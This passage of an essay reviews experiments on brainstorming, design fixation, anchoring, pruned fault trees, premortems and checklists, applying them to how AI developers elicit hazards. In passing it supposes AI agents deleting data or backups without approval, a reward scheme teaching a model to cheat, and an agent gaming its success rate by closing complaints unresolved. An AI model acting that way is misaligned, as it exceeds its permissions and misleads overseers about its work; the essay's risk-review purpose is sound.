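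Diehl and Stroebe considered three possible reasons that people produce fewer ideas in groups. People might fear criticism, leave the effort to others, or lose ideas while waiting for someone else to finish speaking. To test the last possibility, they put people in separate rooms and used signal lights to make some of them take turns. Those who had to wait produced far fewer ideas, even when they could not hear the other speakers. Waiting explained most of the loss in ordinary groups.

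People in groups tend not to notice this. Linsey and colleagues cite research showing that individuals feel more productive when they brainstorm together than when they work alone. A lively hazard workshop could therefore leave everyone satisfied with a shorter list than their separate notes would have produced. The experiments mainly measured the number of ideas, so they are weaker evidence about how varied the ideas were. Discussion also has uses that counting ideas doesn't measure, such as explaining an unfamiliar part of the system or working out whether a hazard is plausible.

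Dividing a topic into parts can help a group produce more ideas. Dennis, Valacich and colleagues (1996), in *Process Structuring in Electronic Brainstorming*, had groups type ideas into a shared computer system. Some groups received the whole question at once, while others received it as three subtopics, one after another. The groups with subtopics produced about 60 percent more ideas. The researchers thought that the shorter time limits had quickened the pace and that the subtopics had spread people's attention more evenly over the problem.

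This is good evidence for using a taxonomy to organise a session. A team reviewing a customer-service agent could spend ten minutes each on refunds, account records and how staff supervise the agent, and would be less likely to spend the whole half hour on refunds. But the three subtopics in the experiment came from the question. As with the category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's memory experiment, the result doesn't show what happens to a part of the problem that the organisers leave out.

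Typing also avoids much of the waiting that Diehl and Stroebe identified, because several people can enter ideas at once. A group whose members speak in turn might gain less from the same subtopics.

Few fixation experiments have used teams. *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods* (Howard, Maier and colleagues, 2013) tested 12 teams of master's students on the three problems from the 1991 study. The teams copied fewer elements of the examples after being taught about fixation. This is more encouraging than the result of the ban in Cambridge, perhaps because an explanation gives people a reason to watch for fixation. But evidence from 12 teams is thin, and teams that copy fewer elements don't necessarily cover more categories.

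### Suggestions from AI models

An AI model can supply prompts on demand, and workshop participants may treat its answers as examples, as a checklist or as contributions from another team member. A research team including Pareek, Zhou and Velloso tested how an image generator affected 60 people doing a visual design task. Those who used the generator fixated more on an initial example than those who didn't, and they produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas.

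The drop in variety may be partly due to the drop in quantity. Writing a request, waiting for an image and studying it all take time, so people with the generator may have had less time for new ideas. Pictures were also the more harmful form of example in *Need something different?*. A written list of hazards from a language model could have a smaller effect on each reader.

A separate danger, that ideas become less varied, appears only when several people use a model. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, gave some writers story ideas from a language model and asked others to write without them. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were more similar to one another.

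In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found the same trade-off. They reanalysed experiments in which people had used ChatGPT for creative tasks such as inventing a toy. The original researchers had judged the ideas one at a time and found that ChatGPT made them more creative. Meincke and colleagues compared the ideas with each other and found that those produced with ChatGPT were usually less diverse.

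Suppose ten reviewers in a hazard elicitation exercise each take five hazards from a model. The combined list gains fifty hazards if the model gives each reviewer different ones, but only five if it gives them all the same ones. Each reviewer's own list grows by five either way, so a trial that scored reviewers separately would find no difference. Overlap between the reviewers' lists would also make any estimate of how many hazards remain undiscovered too low, as it does with a shared checklist.

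*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) found that GPT-4 produced a less diverse pool of product ideas than groups of people did, but that asking it to work through the task in steps closed most of the gap. Models have advanced considerably since these experiments, so the size of the effect may have changed. But even a very capable model that suggests excellent hazards could suggest the same ones to everyone.

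A reviewer who lists hazards before consulting a model at least has a first list that the model did not influence. The earlier results on late cues suggest that listing hazards first would also limit interference with the reviewer's own search, but none of these experiments tested this for hazards.

### Designing a product and imagining a failure

A designer usually needs only one good product, so if an unusual example leads to a deep search in one direction and an excellent design, it doesn't matter much that the designer neglected other directions. But a hazard team that describes ten data leaks well has still failed if it doesn't notice that an agent can delete the backups. The loss of categories that Sio and colleagues found is therefore more serious for hazard elicitation than for design, and the gain in novelty is worth less.

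Copying is also less useful in hazard review than in design. Sio and colleagues found that designers who borrowed more from an example tended to produce better solutions, presumably because many examples contained something worth borrowing. But a reviewer who copies a hazard from a checklist adds nothing to what the organisation already knew, unless they also work out whether and how it could occur in this system. That work can be valuable, but it involves assessing a known hazard rather than discovering a new one.

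There are also reasons to expect less narrowing with hazards. Designs for the same product are alternatives, so a student who has settled on a telescopic frame has less need of a modular one. But an agent can both leak data and delete records, so accepting one hazard gives a reviewer no reason to drop the other. A checklist also offers many short items, whereas most fixation experiments offer one complete solution, so it may be harder to become absorbed in any single item.

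Other differences suggest that people would fixate more when searching for hazards than they did in the experiments. A design brief states what the product must do, so people can check their ideas against it. The engineering academics had such a brief and still borrowed from an unsuitable press. People searching for hazards have no equivalent statement of what the complete list should contain. They may also have built the system they are reviewing and spent months worrying about a few particular failures, whereas people in the experiments became attached to ideas they had formed only minutes earlier.

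Student experiments alone cannot show how these differences balance out. In the University of Cambridge's *Thinking inside the box*, Nathan Crilly, one of the researchers behind the bicycle experiments, says that little is known about fixation in professional projects, where experienced teams work for a long time towards conflicting objectives. Developing an AI agent is this kind of project.

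## Experiments on anchoring and incomplete fault trees

Once a team has listed hazards, it has to judge how likely each one is and how much risk lies outside the list. Psychologists have run experiments on both judgments since the 1970s. In some, they removed items from a list to test whether people would allow for the missing ones.

### How a first number pulls an estimate

In 1974 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65. This pull of an initial value on a later estimate is called anchoring. The value can also come from the question itself. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*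 cites a 1995 study in which people estimated the length of the Mississippi River. The median estimate was 300 miles among people first asked whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and 1,500 miles among those asked the same question about 2,000 miles.

The effect has held up in much larger samples. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) retested 13 effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, and anchoring was one of the ten that replicated consistently. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a LessWrong post, lists the average answers. People told that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet guessed 11,800 feet on average, and people told that it is lower than 45,500 feet guessed 34,500. The averages were much closer together for the distance from San Francisco to New York (2,850 and 3,990 miles), perhaps because people knew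 more about it.

In the original study, people judged whether the true figure was above or below the anchor. In the replication, the researchers told them which it was. Some participants may have taken the anchor as a hint, in which case part of the effect would be reasonable guessing.

These experiments are relevant to how likely a team will think a hazard is, but not to which hazards it will name, because participants didn't have to think of anything new. Suppose a review form still includes last year's estimate that an agent deletes data without approval once in 10,000 sessions. Reviewers of a new agent with wider permissions might raise that to once in 5,000, when they would have said once in 500 without seeing the old figure. If the lab tests only for hazards whose estimated likelihood is above some threshold, the old figure could keep a listed hazard from being tested. Reviewers can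 guard against this by writing down their own estimates before they see the old one.

Anchoring may also explain why people give ranges that are too narrow. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that when people set limits they think are 98 percent certain to contain the true value, 20 to 50 percent of true values fall outside. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from a best guess and adjust too little. Experts also give ranges that are too narrow. In a 1976 study, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed, each giving a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges did. If each range had really had a 50 percent chance and the errors had been independent, the probability of all seven missing would have been 1 in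 128.

### The car that fails to start

The main evidence on incomplete lists comes from a 1978 paper, which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) reprinted as *Fault Trees*. They showed college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. It had six named branches and a residual branch, "all other problems". Each named branch listed specific causes, such as lights left on overnight or a cracked distributor cap. The students estimated how many of 100 trips delayed by a starting failure were due to each branch.

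Some students saw the full tree, and others saw a pruned tree with three of the named branches missing. All of them read in the instructions that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The table gives the average number of failures, out of 100, that each group assigned to each branch.

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
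| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | missing |
| Starting system | 19.5 | missing | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | missing | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1 | missing | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *Correct figure for "all other problems"* | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The correct figures assume that all three groups would have answered alike if they had seen the full tree. Students who did see it attributed 19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 = 39.0 failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief. When those branches were removed, all 39.0 should have moved to the residual branch, raising it from 7.8 to 46.8. Students who saw the pruned tree put 14.0 there, so the residual branch gained 6.2 of the missing 39.0, or about 16 percent. With the other pruned tree, it gained 14.9 of 53.3, or 28 percent.

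Even the 16 percent overstates how much the students noticed. The four remaining branches accounted for 61.1 failures on the full tree. If the students had forgotten about ignition faults, starter motors and vandals and simply scaled those four branches up to total 100, the battery's share would have been 26.4 / 61.1, or 43.2 percent, and the residual branch's share 7.8 / 61.1, or 12.8 percent. Their actual figures were almost the same, at 43.2 and 14.0 percent.

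Students with the other pruned tree did a little better. They put the residual share at 22.7 percent, compared with the 16.7 percent that scaling up would have given. Their tree had no battery branch, and that omission may have been hard to overlook.

In a second study with the same result, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start at all. A short list of hazards could therefore lower a team's estimate of the total risk as well as its estimate of what the list leaves out.

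Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged the same causes to be more important when the tree presented them as two branches instead of one. Adding detail within the branches made little difference. For the same reason, a hazard list with six entries for data leaks and one for deleted records could make leaks look like the bigger problem.

### Experienced mechanics

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were.

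The reported figures show that the mechanics did better than that suggests. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree and assigned 38.1 failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, and 6.0 to the residual branch. Another sixteen saw the tree without those three branches. They should have put 44.1 failures in the residual branch but put 21.5 there. They had moved about 41 percent of the missing failures to that branch, compared with 16 percent for students who saw the same tree. Scaling up the remaining branches proportionally would have put only 9.7 there, so the mechanics clearly allowed for some causes the tree left out. They still missed more than half of those failures, in a subject they worked on every day. With groups this small, the exact percentages could easily be off.

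Later work supports this reading. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't fully adjust for what was missing. Nobody has decades of experience with AI agents, so a lab's reviewers may be more like the students than the mechanics.

### Why people underrate what is missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. One is availability, meaning the missing causes don't come to mind. "All other problems" is a poor cue for remembering a faulty spark plug, whereas "ignition system" is a good one. The students in Tulving and Pearlstone's memory experiment had the same trouble recalling words without the category names.

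Another explanation is ambiguity. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor could belong to either system, so someone who thinks of it but finds no branch for the starting system may reasonably count it under the battery. The last explanation is credibility. People may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, and conclude that little is left over.

Russo and Kolzow changed the cover story to make the tree more or less credible. In separate tasks, they observed which causes people came up with and how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity in the causes or categories added to it where a tree's designers could not remove that ambiguity. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree should contain. Noting on a checklist that its author is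 not an authority would therefore probably not help much.

The 1978 experiment can't show that the pruned tree stopped people from thinking of ignition faults, because every group that Slovic and colleagues describe saw a tree of some kind. The students also gave numbers instead of listing causes, so some may have thought of the ignition and underrated it.

The experiments support the critics' worry that an incomplete list looks nearly complete to the people using it. Students given the first pruned tree thought its three named branches covered 86 percent of failures. A team that confident in its checklist would have little reason to keep searching, but this is an inference, because the participants were not searching for failures.

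People also misjudge the likelihood of hazards that are on the list, because some come to mind more easily than others. Slovic and colleagues report that people judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death in the United States as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. Two newspapers on opposite coasts carried about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease. The newspapers may have shaped people's beliefs or reflected them. Either way, reviewers who have all read about PocketOS losing its customer data may overrate deletion compared with a duller failure, such as incomplete logs.

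### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler offered a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death due to an accident" covers the same deaths as "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but the longer version brings more ways of dying to mind.

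In the theory, each description *A* has some amount of support *s*(*A*), which is the strength of the evidence a person finds for it. The judged probability of *A* as against *B* is

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

Replacing a broad description with a list of its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, can raise the support people find for it. In an invented example, a reviewer finds 9 units of support for the hazards on a checklist and 1 unit for the residual branch, "anything else", so the branch's judged probability is 1/10, or 10 percent. Someone then rewrites the branch as "errors spreading to other software, approvals reused for later deletions, staff no longer checking refunds, or anything else". If each of the four parts has 0.6 units of support, the total is 2.4 and the judged probability rises to 2.4 / 11.4, or 21 percent, even though the branch covers the same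 events as before.

The theory fits both main results of the fault tree study. Splitting a branch unpacks it, so people judge it more important. Pruning a tree puts several detailed branches back into the vague phrase "all other problems", so people give them less weight. Tversky and Koehler also found that when people judge the parts of an event separately, their estimates add up to more than their estimate for the whole, and that this effect is stronger for probabilities than for frequencies. The students judged frequencies, since they divided up 100 failures. A lab that asks for probabilities might see a larger bias.

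A research team including Wisniewski found that unpacking a broad description didn't generally raise its estimated probability. When the named example was atypical of its category, people judged the unpacked description less likely than the broad one. Illustrating "anything else" with a far-fetched scenario, such as an agent bribing a building contractor, could therefore make reviewers take the residual branch less seriously.

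### The number of categories

People may also lean towards giving each category on a list an equal share of the probability, especially when they know little about the subject. Fox and Rottenstreich tested this in 2003 by wording the same question in two ways. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities and pulls answers towards 1/2, while asking which day will be hottest suggests seven and pulls them towards 1/7. The effect persisted when people had some relevant information. After people read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, their median estimate of the applicant's chance of success was 40 percent under one wording and 23 percent under the other.

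This tendency toward equal shares would make the residual branch grow after pruning even if people didn't notice anything missing, because an equal share is 14 percent with seven branches and 25 percent with four. It would also help explain the result for split branches, since two equal shares out of eight are more than one out of seven. The students' answers were far from equal, so this tendency can only have been one influence among several.

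Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. Most of the results for probability judgments held up, including the one about the job applicant, though the effects were weaker. In the original study of actual choices, 23 percent of people took a risky bet under one wording and 11 percent under the other, but this result did not consistently replicate. There is therefore better evidence that a list's layout changes the probabilities people state than that it changes what they decide to do.

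### Attempts at a remedy

A plain warning achieved little in the 1978 experiment. Every student read that the categories were probably incomplete and had a residual branch for other failures, but the students still assigned most of the missing failures to the named branches. Training people to judge their confidence has had modest success. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. Without training, they gave odds of more than 50 to 1 for over half of their answers. Another group, which first heard a 20-minute lecture on odds and calibration, gave odds of at least 50 to 1 about a third of the time. Only 83 percent of those answers were correct, although odds that high imply at least 98 percent.

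Asking people to think of missing causes can backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people asked for more causes of failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people asked for fewer. They found the longer task harder and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that not much was missing. In further experiments, this happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. A workshop leader who demands ten hazards from outside the checklist may therefore leave newcomers more confident in the checklist. Asking them for two or three would be safer if the goal is a realistic estimate of what remains. A leader who wants a longer list could still ask for ten and not rely on the newcomers' estimates afterwards.

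The pruned trees also suggest a check for developers, though the researchers did not test it as a remedy. Students with the first pruned tree estimated that only 14.0 failures in 100 lay outside the battery, the fuel system and the engine. Students with the second attributed 77.3 to the starting system, the ignition and mischief, which are all outside those three branches. Each estimate looks reasonable alone, but they can't both be right. A developer that wants to estimate its residual branch, or what Anthropic treats as risk outside its listed threat pathways, could give two groups of reviewers different halves of its list. If the first group's residual estimate is far below what the second group assigns to the hazards in its own half, the developer has reason to distrust the first group's estimate.

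## Trials of the premortem

A premortem doesn't supply a list of hazards, so it can't make an incomplete list look complete, as the pruned fault trees did. The exercise is popular, but researchers have seldom tested it. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, found 278,000 Google results for the premortem but described only five studies, which made up most of the empirical work since Klein's 2007 article. Those studies measured different things, from confidence in a flu plan to how well students took one another's perspective.

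### Klein's procedure and his reasons for it

In a premortem, the leader asks a team that has heard the plan to imagine that it has failed. Each person writes down reasons for the failure alone, including those they would normally keep to themselves for fear of seeming tactless. They then take turns reading their reasons aloud, starting with the project manager, who later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

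Klein's main argument for the premortem is that it makes doubts easier to voice. People who know a project well often have doubts but don't voice them while the team is planning. In an ordinary critique, a doubter has to tell colleagues that their plan might fail, whereas in a premortem the leader has already declared that it failed and asked the team to explain why. In one premortem at a very large company, an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest waned when the chief executive retired.

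McDermott (2023) describes how Klein demonstrated the problem at a class on premortems in 2022. Klein gave the participants time to read the agenda and then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed that some events were in an odd order.

Klein also expects a premortem to loosen people's attachment to a plan and make them quicker to notice early signs of trouble. The social argument, that a premortem makes doubts easier to voice, is probably the most relevant to an AI developer. An engineer who suspects that a colleague's reward scheme is teaching a model to cheat may not want to say so a week before launch. But a premortem that works this way brings out hazards that somebody already had in mind, without necessarily helping anyone imagine new ones.

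### The 30 percent claim

In his article, Klein supports the method with one figure, from a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. They studied prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened. Klein says they found that it "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

In one study, people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so the study didn't show that the reasons were better, as Collins points out in *The premortem*.

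Suppose a reviewer who thinks about what might go wrong with a project lists 10 reasons it could fail, and one who assumes it has already failed lists 13. The three extra reasons could be new hazards, but they could also be far-fetched, or variants of the first 10. Because an imagined failure has no true cause, a researcher who wanted to check the reasons would have to wait for a real failure, establish its causes and compare them with the list.

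*Back to the Future* also examined whether it matters if people look forward or back in time. Collins attributes the 30 percent to certainty about the outcome. If that is right, the important part of a premortem is announcing that the project has failed, and the leader may not need to ask everyone to imagine being a year in the future.

Later users have stretched the claim further, turning a count of reasons into a measure of how well people identify risks. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 guide by a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, cites Klein's article as evidence that assuming failure improves people's ability to identify risks by up to 30 percent.

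### Confidence in the plan

The best-supported effect of a premortem is lower confidence. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) compared the premortem with listing pros and cons, listing only cons, writing a critique, and a control condition. Collins reports that 178 university students assessed a plan for an H1N1 flu lockdown, and that the premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as either kind of list did. Confidence recovered when the students then proposed solutions, and the recovery was largest among those who had done the premortem.

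A smaller follow-up in 2020, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott's *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence. The researchers asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university warning of a possible security breach and giving them five days to change their passwords. Some students explained why this plan had failed completely, some explained why it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who explained a failure. In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or with group discussion. The researchers found no reliable difference in confidence, but with so few students they could easily have missed one. They conclude that the premortem led to better idea generation, but they measured only confidence and understanding and left the reasons and solutions for later studies.

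Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people judge a hypothetical event more likely after explaining how it could happen. A premortem should therefore reduce confidence in a sound plan as well as a bad one. To show that premortems improve judgment, researchers would have to compare people's confidence with how their plans turned out.

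It is also unclear whether people who become less confident act differently. *Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or said how many anagrams they would solve. Some then did a premortem, in which they imagined a bad outcome and listed at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good outcome, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no imagining exercise. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but the people who did it were no more likely to take action, such as doing research or changing their prediction.

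That result is a warning for AI developers, since a workshop that worries everyone but leads to no new test or safeguard has achieved little. But it isn't a full test of Klein's method, because the participants worked alone on personal predictions and goals, and no project manager reviewed their reasons afterwards to improve a plan.

### The number of reasons

Whether a premortem produces more reasons depends on what it is compared with. Dickinson reports that Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009), in *Impact of the Type of Audit Team Discussions on Auditors' Generation of Material Frauds*, tested it on 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms and found that those who used a premortem suggested more possible frauds, and of higher quality, than those who brainstormed.

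The premortem's advantage is less consistent when it is compared with a stronger method. At Michigan Technological University, 72 people from student and other university organisations reviewed their own group's plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or a worst-case scenario exercise. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced. In a second experiment, 82 people reviewed a complex plan that was new to them, and the premortem produced more reasons. Perhaps it helps more when people don't know the plan well. If so, outside experts reviewing an AI agent would benefit more than the engineers who built it. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and one positive result out of two could be chance.

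A worst-case exercise also makes people think about failure, so comparing it with a premortem is a fair test of what the premortem's particular framing adds. Ordinary brainstorming is a looser comparison, because a premortem also has people write alone and then take turns, which can help by itself. A field experiment with 2,614 auditors working on 150 audits did not test premortems, but it found that teams that wrote down ideas separately or took turns identified more distinct fraud risks than teams that held an open discussion. Imagining failure may therefore not explain all of a premortem's gain over brainstorming.

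The largest record of premortems in practice comes from EFCOG, which collected the results of 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility in South Carolina. They identified 1,232 risks, averaging 32 risks and about three hours each. EFCOG concludes that the technique finds risks "far more efficiently than other techniques", but it had no comparison group and reports no timings for any other technique.

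Projects at the site usually followed a premortem with a review of each part of the work, such as design, construction and testing. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 (74 percent) came from premortems and 112 from the later reviews. The premortem's share overstates how much better it was at finding risks, because whichever method goes first gets credit for the obvious ones. About 19 percent of the premortem risks were major, meaning they were rated high or involved events outside anyone's control, such as natural disasters. The proportion was similar in the later reviews. If it was also 19 percent of those 112 risks, the premortems missed roughly 20 major ones.

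EFCOG offers two explanations for the risks found later. The teams knew more about their projects by then, and the later reviews used guide lists and risk categories. The record doesn't show how much each contributed, but experienced teams did find serious risks with a structured method after an open exercise had apparently stopped producing new ones. That fits the memory experiments in which late cues did no measurable harm.

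### New kinds of reason

A longer list could still cover the same few categories. Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a trial comparing the premortem with brainstorming, comes closest to testing for unfamiliar hazards. According to Collins and Dickinson, Gallop randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, with 51 people using the premortem and 50 brainstorming. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, and to recommend changes.

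A panel of senior faculty members, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored every risk for creativity and plausibility. Risks that scored above 70 on both were classed as "quality" risks, and the premortem teams found significantly more of them. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check whether teams identified serious risks that the original project team had missed. The premortem teams did better here too.

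This is much stronger evidence than a count of reasons, because the missed risks had actually mattered and the teams had no list that named them. But there were only 17 to 25 teams of four to six people, and people in the same team don't produce independent results. The premortem teams may also have benefited from writing individually, if the brainstorming teams talked from the start. Finally, creative answers can cover a narrow range of risks. A team could find six creative ways for the new fuse to go off too early and never consider how the crew would store it.

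In both of the Michigan experiments' comparisons between the premortem and the worst-case exercise, the two methods produced significantly different distributions of reasons across categories. The premortem therefore seems to change which kinds of failure people think about, even when it doesn't increase the number of reasons. But a different distribution doesn't necessarily cover more categories. If one method yielded 20 hazards about data leaks, 10 about refunds and 5 about record-keeping, and another yielded 5, 10 and 20 respectively, the distributions would be very different, but both would cover three categories.

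Gandhi and colleagues found that people who imagined failing were more likely than the others to blame causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Some of that may be accurate, because luck does ruin basketball predictions. But if AI developers react the same way, they could list malicious customers, careless users and unreliable suppliers in a premortem and say less about the rewards and permissions they chose themselves. Alignment failures come largely from such choices. A team could check for this by marking each reason as internal or external before finishing the premortem.

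Who takes part may matter as much as the framing. Dickinson describes a cybersecurity study by Faily, Parkin and Lyle in which people with no background in information technology readily contributed to a premortem on a highly technical project. EFCOG recommends inviting a "wild card", someone with broad experience and no direct connection to the project. Neither source reports a test of whether such outsiders add new categories of risk, but outsiders probably don't share the specialists' habits of thought.

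*Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, 2022) describes a more recent example from a mixed team. The team was designing a tablet that people with little computer experience could borrow from a library to reach a human tutor. Its software developers and specialists in human behaviour had been worrying about different risks. The six team members held one premortem on using the tablet and another on borrowing and returning it, which together took about an hour and a half. They identified 17 possible failures in the first and 13 in the second.

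One failure from the second session was that a borrower might put the tablet in the library's returns box, where it would be crushed. The tablet and the box could both be working as intended, much like the anti-theft devices and the ferries. The team judged 15 of its 33 proposed solutions to be new to everyone, but gave no such count for the failures. There was no comparison group, so the case can't show whether a single premortem on the whole system, or an ordinary discussion, would have found the returns box problem. For high-hazard work, Bettin and colleagues recommend the premortem only alongside more deliberate methods. They also suggest combining individual brainstorming with a taxonomy of known risks.

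### Whether one imagined failure narrows the search

In Klein's premortem, the leader says that the project has failed but not how, which leaves people free to imagine different failures. In practice a leader may say more. EFCOG tells the facilitator to describe a project that is far over budget and long past its deadline, with lawsuits under way and people losing their jobs. A team that hears this will easily think of cost overruns and missed deadlines, but may be slower to think of a project that finished on time and hurt somebody two years later.

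Asking reviewers to imagine that a project has failed "spectacularly" could be a poor way to find alignment failures, because some of them would look like success for months. Reviewers might think first of deleted databases rather than a customer-service agent that has an excellent success rate because it closes difficult complaints without resolving them.

The trials give only indirect evidence on whether this happens. The shift towards external causes suggests that an imagined failure can steer people towards some explanations, but an experiment with army cadets suggests the opposite. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 officer cadets at Michigan Technological University attempted six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. The paper reports that teams made better plans and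 fewer errors with the premortem, fixated less while solving problems, and took no longer overall.

This trial measured what teams did as well as what they said, and it compared each team with itself, so differences in ability between teams can't explain the results. But the cadets saw within minutes whether a plan worked. A team can also become less fixated on one way across an obstacle without imagining a wider range of failures. A premortem could make a team more willing to change its plan but fix its attention on one way the plan could fail.

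An older method, the "crystal ball" technique, deals with that danger directly. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, 1996) tested it for the US Army. An officer picks a judgment that seems certain, imagines that an infallible crystal ball has shown it to be wrong, and explains how it could be wrong. The officer then imagines that the ball has ruled out that explanation and gives another, repeating this step until the set of explanations is thorough and varied. One officer was sure that an enemy would cross a river at a particular point, and the exercise produced nine ways the prediction could fail. For example, the enemy might have no equipment for crossing rivers, might not need to cross, or might come by air.

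The test results were weak. Twenty-nine officers at one base had 90 minutes of training, and eight at another base did other exercises. After adjustment for earlier scores, trained officers gave 2.25 arguments per question and the others 1.73, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference in quality came close to significance but did not reach it. The trained officers' arguments were more relevant, with 75 percent of their statements supporting or opposing the judgment in question, compared with 61 percent for the others. The experiment provides little evidence about the crystal ball itself, because the comparison group had only eight people and the training also covered how to handle conflicting evidence. Cohen and colleagues also did not measure range, so it remains unclear whether rejecting explanations leads people to new categories or to variations on the first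 one.

Another possible remedy is to give each person a different failure to explain. One reviewer of a customer-service agent could assume that customers lost money, another that account records disappeared, and a third that every measure looked excellent while complaints went unanswered. None of the trials described here did this. ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, a course taught by Klein, offers three adaptations of the method, but they are for ranking failures, planning for success, and weighing the risks of acting against those of doing nothing.

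Giving team members different specific failures has some indirect support, since people who start in different places can produce a broader combined list. But a specific failure is more like an example than Klein's open announcement is, and people given one might stay close to it. A fair trial would give every team the same time for silent writing, with some teams sharing one open-ended failure and others dividing up several specific ones. Researchers would then count separately the hazards that fit none of the assigned failures. If the teams with specific failures found fewer of those, the method would be broadening the list only in areas its organisers had already considered.

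## Experiments on checklists for finding risks and defects

Researchers have tested checklists and similar aids on software developers, medical students, construction crews and security analysts. Few of these trials measured how well people find hazards that the aid leaves out.

### Attention and content in code review

A checklist can help by drawing people's attention to a topic and by telling them what to look for within it. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) separated these effects in an online experiment with 150 people, most of them working software engineers. Each person reviewed the same 160 lines of code, which registered new users for a web service. The researchers had planted two security flaws. One copied users' personal data into an error log, and the other protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

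One group received no special instructions. The researchers asked the other three to look for security problems. One of those three had no checklist, one got a general checklist with 22 items, and one got a seven-item version tailored to this code. Both checklists had items that pointed to the two flaws.

| | No mention of security | Request only | Request and 22 items | Request and 7 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
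| Number of people | 33 | 41 | 35 | 41 |
| Found the data in the error log | 3% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Found the use of MD5 | 21% | 61% | 57% | 68% |

The share of people who found at least one flaw rose threefold, from 24 percent (8 of 33) in the first group to 72 percent (84 of 117) in the other three groups combined. Braz and colleagues say the request made people eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure compares the odds, which are the number of people who found a flaw divided by the number who found none. The odds rose from 8/25 to 84/33, or about eightfold. Neither checklist added a statistically significant improvement to the request.

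Without the group that received only the request, the checklists would have appeared to raise the share of people who noticed the error log from 3 to 46 percent. An AI developer could similarly overestimate the effect of an alignment checklist by comparing a workshop that uses one with an ordinary design review. A fairer comparison group would get no checklist, only one sentence asking how the model might pursue something nobody intended.

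The reviewers' comments suggest why the checklists added so little. Some reviewers had noticed the flaws before they consulted the list, and a few ignored it. Others didn't know enough for a reminder to help. One had thought MD5 was a good choice, and an item about weak algorithms is of little use to someone who doesn't know which ones are weak. The groups were also so small that a real gain of ten percentage points could have gone undetected.

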